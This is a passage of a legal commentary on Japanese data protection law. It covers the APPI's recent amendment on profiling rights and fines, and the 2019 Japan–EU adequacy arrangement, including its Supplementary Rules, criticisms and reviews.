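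The Diet gave two groups something like the individual right that Ishii had considered. People whom a company identifies by their facial features will be able to demand that it stop, even if it has broken no rule, and so will children under 16 or their legal representatives. Both rights have exceptions. Adults whom a company scores from their purchases can make such a demand only if the existing conditions are met, so the Diet evidently did not think profiling alone justified the stronger right.

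The amendment also gives the PPC its first power to impose administrative fines. A company does not have to pay if it took due care to prevent the violation, which fits Yamamoto's argument surprisingly well. The government discussed a company that shares data for AI development with a partner that secretly uses them to profile individuals. The company would probably escape a fine if it had checked the partner properly, but might not if it had simply believed what the partner said. Watanabe therefore advises companies to keep records of their checks and write audit rights into their contracts.

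The fines are narrower than the EU's. They apply only to certain violations that affect more than 1,000 people and do serious enough harm, and the PPC bases them on the company's gains, not its turnover. They cover unlawful transfers, deceptive collection and misuse of the exception for statistics, but only some breaches of Article 19, mainly those that involve a third party likely to act illegally. A bank that scores its own applicants unfairly does not obviously fit any of these categories. Japan has adopted the kind of incentive Yamamoto admired, but has not applied it to the decisions he was writing about.

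Committees in both houses added non-binding resolutions. Both noted, in the same words, reports that companies widely use accurate profiling to infer beliefs and other sensitive matters from people's advertising and shopping histories. They asked the government to keep studying how to regulate profiling, based on foreign legal systems. The committees named a practice that worries them, which begins to answer Ishii's question of whether Japan needs a rule. Their request to work from foreign law is harder to reconcile with her advice.

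The government has until 16 July 2028 to bring the main part of the amendment into force, and the next three-yearly review comes after that. If the government leaves profiling to that review, Japan may not decide on a rule until 2031 or later.

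## What does the 2019 Japan–EU adequacy arrangement do, and how does she judge it?

On 23 January 2019, the European Commission found that companies covered by the APPI protect data from Europe well enough to receive it without special permission, even though Japan has no general rule on profiling. The PPC adopted a matching decision about Europe. Ishii warned in her preface that Japan has to keep working to retain this status, which it gained in its first outside evaluation. She had also learned from interviews that multinational card networks would still need other legal tools for much of their data.

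### Two decisions, one in each direction

The GDPR gives a company three routes for sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA):

- **An adequacy decision (Article 45).** The Commission has approved the destination, so the company needs no further authorisation.
- **Appropriate safeguards (Article 46).** The company binds the recipient itself, usually with standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. A corporate group can instead adopt binding corporate rules, which a data protection authority has to approve.
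- **Exceptions for specific situations (Article 49).** These include the person's explicit consent and transfers necessary for a contract, such as a hotel booking abroad.

The legal test for adequacy is whether the other country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The European Commission stressed in its decision on Japan, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.1.2019 pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2019), that this does not require copying EU rules point by point. A country may use different means if they work in practice.

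The PPC acted under Article 24 of the APPI (now Article 28). This article generally requires a business to get people's consent before sending their data to a third party abroad, but makes an exception for countries that the PPC recognises as equivalent. A company in Kyoto can therefore share data with a partner in Munich on the same terms as with one in Osaka. The National Law Review described the result of the two decisions as the world's largest area of secure data flows.

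In his foreword to Ishii's book, Horibe reports that the talks took 80 meetings and 300 hours, and calls the outcome the first mutual recognition of its kind in the world.

The Commission's decision covers only businesses, which under the APPI include non-profit organisations, and not the public sector. It also excludes the press, professional writers, universities, religious bodies and political bodies when they use data for their characteristic activities. The decision therefore covers a university's staff records but not its research data.

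### One customer record and the five Supplementary Rules

The Commission did not find the APPI sufficient on its own, so the PPC had to add five Supplementary Rules. The PPC adopted them on 15 June 2018, and they bind Japanese businesses in the same way as the Act.

Suppose a travel agency in Brussels sends a customer's record to a tour operator in Tokyo. It contains her name, address and travel dates, and a note that she booked through her trade union. The agency needs a legal ground and a specific purpose for this under the GDPR, as it would for sharing the record with a company in Paris. Once the record arrives, the operator has to be able to recognise it as European for as long as it holds it, for example by tagging it or keeping it in a separate database. The five rules then apply as follows:

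1. **Sensitive data.** The APPI's list of sensitive information did not mention sex life, sexual orientation or trade union membership. Rule 1 adds them for European data. The operator therefore needs the customer's consent to acquire the note about her union, with limited exceptions.
2. **Short retention.** In 2019 the APPI gave people no right to see, correct or stop the use of data that a business planned to delete within six months. Rule 2 gives the customer these rights even if the operator deletes her record soon after the trip.
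3. **Purpose.** A Japanese business that obtained data from another business was in principle free to choose a new purpose for them. Rule 3 ties the operator, and anyone in Japan who later receives the record, to the purpose for which the agency sent it. If that was to arrange a trip, the operator needs her consent to advertise ski holidays to her.
4. **Transfers to a third country.** Rule 4 limits the ways in which the operator may send the record out of Japan.
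5. **Anonymisation.** The APPI let a business treat data as anonymous while it kept the information needed to restore the names, provided that it kept this key secure. Under Rule 5 the operator has to destroy the key, or the record remains personal data.

Under Rule 4, the operator can pass the record to a hotel in Bangkok with the customer's consent, after telling her which country the data will go to and what else she needs to know to decide. It can also sign a contract that binds the hotel to the standards of the APPI and the Supplementary Rules. Even with a contract, the APPI's ordinary rules on sharing data apply, so the operator needs her consent to the disclosure or has to tell her in advance and let her object. If it cannot reach her, it may send the record only under one of a few general exceptions, for example to protect someone's life.

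The operator would not need a contract if the PPC had recognised Thailand as equivalent, but by 2023 it had recognised only the EEA and the United Kingdom. The operator also cannot rely on the hotel's membership of the Cross Border Privacy Rules, a certification scheme run by the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. The Commission objected that the scheme creates no binding relationship between the two companies and protects data less well. This restricts Japan, which takes part in the scheme.

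The rules also make enforcement stricter for European data. Normally, the PPC first issues a recommendation, which it can turn into a binding order if the business ignores it and serious harm is imminent. For European data, the PPC always treats an unjustified refusal to follow the recommendation as serious and imminent harm.

### The missing rule on automated decisions

None of the five rules deals with automated decisions. The European Commission acknowledged that the APPI had no general provision on them, but concluded that this was "unlikely to affect the level of protection". It pointed out that some sectors had their own rules. Japan's supervisory guidelines for major banks, for example, required a bank to give specific reasons for refusing a loan. More importantly, the EU company that had collected the data would typically make any automated decision, so the GDPR would apply. A Japanese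 company that dealt directly with people in the EU would usually be offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour, so the GDPR would apply to it too.

This is convincing for the travel customer, but less so when a company in Japan evaluates people it has no dealings with. A Japanese parent company could use software to rank the employees of its subsidiary in Lyon, and the subsidiary could dismiss whoever came last. The guidelines for banks would not help those employees. The CJEU's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 strengthens this concern, because it treats producing a score as the decision if another company draws strongly on that score. On that reasoning, the decision about the Lyon employees might be made in Japan, whereas the Commission had assumed that the decision-maker would normally be in the EU. The subsidiary would still have its own duties under the GDPR.

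The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) repeated that assumption eight months before *SCHUFA*. It added that the APPI's 2020 amendment had given people more protection. The PPC had told Commission officials that it would regard profiling as improper if the profiling was discriminatory or interfered unjustifiably with someone's rights. The PPC's revised guidelines also require a business that analyses people's behaviour or interests to describe its purpose clearly enough for those people to foresee what the business will do. These changes help against unfair profiling, but they do not give anyone the right to have a human review a decision.

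### Police requests and complaints

Japanese authorities can also access data held in Tokyo, so Japan's government gave the European Commission written assurances about this access, signed at ministerial and agency level.

The police can obtain the customer's record with a warrant from a judge, which requires a concrete suspicion that someone has committed a crime. They can also send the tour operator an "enquiry sheet", a standard form requesting information they need for a specific investigation. The operator may refuse without penalty, but if it agrees, it does not need the customer's consent. Authorities seeking information for national security purposes also depend on voluntary cooperation, because they cannot compel disclosure before a crime has occurred. How well this protects the customer depends partly on how willing companies are to refuse the police.

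If the operator itself misuses a person's data, that person can complain to it, ask the PPC to mediate or go to court. The court can order the operator to show the person the data, correct them or stop using them unlawfully. The person does not have to prove harm to get such an order, but must prove both harm and fault to get damages.

Japan created a separate procedure, run by the PPC, that lets people whose data arrived under the adequacy decision complain about Japanese public authorities. A person can write to the PPC directly or through the data protection authority at home, and the PPC takes the complaint up with the agency concerned. The agency must cooperate and correct any violation. The person doesn't have to find out which agency was responsible or which Japanese law it broke.

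### What Ishii concluded

Adequacy covers transfers from the EEA to Japan, but a card payment may involve several countries. If a French tourist pays for dinner in Osaka, the card network may process the payment in the United States or Singapore. Drawing on interviews from 2016 and 2018, Ishii reported that multinational card networks still needed contract clauses or binding corporate rules. She also reported that the exceptions for individual transfers do not cover large, systematic flows. For example, the contract exception may cover a traveller's single hotel booking, but a network that sends millions of records every day cannot rely on it.

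She did these interviews before the adequacy decision, but nothing in the decision contradicts them. The PPC's interviews with companies and trade associations also suggest that contracts remain essential. According to the European Commission, companies said they most commonly used a contract when they sent European data on from Japan. At the time of the first review, the PPC offered no model clauses for these contracts, so a small company had to draft its own.

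In her preface, Ishii discusses what the decision requires of Japan and takes no position on whether the Commission was right to approve it. The law supports her warning. The GDPR requires the Commission to review each adequacy decision at least every four years, and to suspend or repeal it if protection is no longer adequate. The CJEU can also annul a decision, as it did with the Privacy Shield.

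This warning is in some tension with her advice not to fixate on the gap with the EU, since a country that wants to keep its adequacy status has to watch that gap. The Supplementary Rules partly resolve the tension, because where a difference matters only for European data, the PPC can add a rule for those data. Parliament can still consider separately whether people in Japan need the same protection.

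### The criticism and the replies

The European Data Protection Board gave its opinion on the draft decision in December 2018. It did not expect Japan to replicate the GDPR and welcomed the improvements made during the talks, but it had several concerns, including whether European data would keep their extra protection for as long as they were held in Japan. The PPC had to explain that a business must record the European origin of the data for as long as it needs that information to follow the Supplementary Rules, even though the APPI's general duty to keep records lasts only one to three years.

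The Board had also asked whether the PPC's guidelines bind companies. The PPC answered that the courts rely on them and that it knew of no court that had departed from them. The European Commission accepted this, citing one 2006 judgment from Osaka, which is weak evidence for a claim about the courts in general.

Consent was another concern, because the APPI gives no general right to withdraw it. In response to a related doubt, the Commission listed the usual ways of consenting in the PPC's guidelines, such as ticking a box or clicking a button, and noted that all of them are express. But Ishii had written a few months earlier that Japanese law can also accept implied consent. The Commission's description was probably too favourable, since listing the usual methods does not rule out others. The difference matters most for transfers to a third country, where consent is the APPI's default condition.

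The European Parliament went further in a resolution that same month. Its members asked the Commission to show how Japan made up for the missing rules on automated decisions. They considered the fines too low to be effective and were worried by press reports of mass surveillance by a Japanese signals intelligence agency.

Parliament had the better argument on fines. A business that disobeyed a PPC order faced a fine of at most 300,000 yen, then about 2,400 euros, though the individuals responsible could go to prison for up to six months. The Commission thought the threat of a criminal penalty was a strong deterrent, but Japan itself later raised the maximum fine for companies to 100 million yen. On surveillance, the Commission relied mainly on Japanese law and the government's assurances, which are good evidence of what the agencies are allowed to do but much weaker evidence of what they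 actually do.

In Japan, the legal scholar Takayuki Kato argued in 2017 against following the EU standard at all. One reply is that the Commission did not ask Japan to adopt the GDPR, and the Supplementary Rules left the law unchanged for data collected in Japan. As a result, though, a Tokyo company owed its Belgian customers more protection than its Japanese ones, which is difficult to defend to the Japanese customers. Parliament partly closed this gap in 2020 by amending the law to extend the substance of Rule 2 and the consent requirements of Rule 4 to everyone. Commission officials welcomed the change as convergence, but someone who shares Kato's view could cite it as evidence that the EU standard spreads once a country has accepted it for European data.

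### The first review

The Commission and the Japanese authorities held their review meeting on 26 October 2021, and the results came out in April 2023. The delay let the officials take account of two amendments to the APPI. They concluded that the amendments had brought Japanese law closer to the GDPR and that the finding of adequacy still held.

The 2020 amendment created a looser regime for "pseudonymised" information, from which a business has removed the identifying details without necessarily destroying them. The Act did not expressly limit the use of this information to statistics, although the PPC said that this was essentially the intention. The Commission asked for clarity, so the PPC added a Supplementary Rule under which European data in this form may be used only for statistical purposes and not to make decisions about individuals. The PPC also dropped the old Rule 2, which the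 Act had made unnecessary, and the revised rules took effect on 1 April 2023.

The officials were less satisfied with enforcement. The PPC's figures for April 2019 to September 2020 show how much it preferred advice to compulsion:

| Action by the PPC | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests for reports or documents | 459 |
| Guidance to businesses | 210 |
| Mediation after complaints | 45 |
| On-site inspections | 6 |
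| Recommendations | 5 |
| Binding orders | 2 |
| Fines or prison sentences for breaking an order | 0 |

These figures cover the APPI as a whole. The PPC had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules and opened no investigations into them. It said it had found no problems and that companies either kept European data separate or applied the stricter rules to all their data.

The absence of complaints is weak evidence that companies complied. A customer in Brussels would probably not know that a tour operator had misused her record, and the PPC described its telephone inquiry line as "Japanese only", although staff helped in English when they could. The PPC's guidelines on international transfers did not mention the Supplementary Rules. The European Commission therefore asked for better guidance and random checks, which the PPC said it was considering. This supports Ishii's warning,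 since most of the remaining work fell to the regulator rather than parliament.

### Research, the public sector and the 2026 amendment

In September 2025, the EU and Japan concluded talks on extending the arrangement to academia and research. Japan's 2021 reform had made this easier by replacing the APPI's broad exclusion for academic research with narrower exceptions. The Commission has to adopt a decision before the extension can authorise any transfers. Without that decision, a hospital in Munich that shares patient data with a university in Kyoto for research has to use contract clauses or another transfer route under the GDPR.

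The 2019 decision does not cover transfers to Japanese ministries or city governments. Since April 2023 both have been subject to the APPI and the PPC's oversight, but the PPC can only inspect public bodies, advise them and make recommendations. Because it cannot fine them or give them binding orders, extending adequacy to the public sector would require more confidence that these bodies follow its advice.

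The July 2026 amendment will also matter at the next review, which is due by 2027. The PPC's first administrative fines partly address the European Parliament's criticism. The new exception for sharing data to produce statistics is more awkward, because the Supplementary Rules restrict European data to the purpose for which the EU company sent them. The PPC may have to write another rule for European data, as it did for pseudonymised information in 2023.
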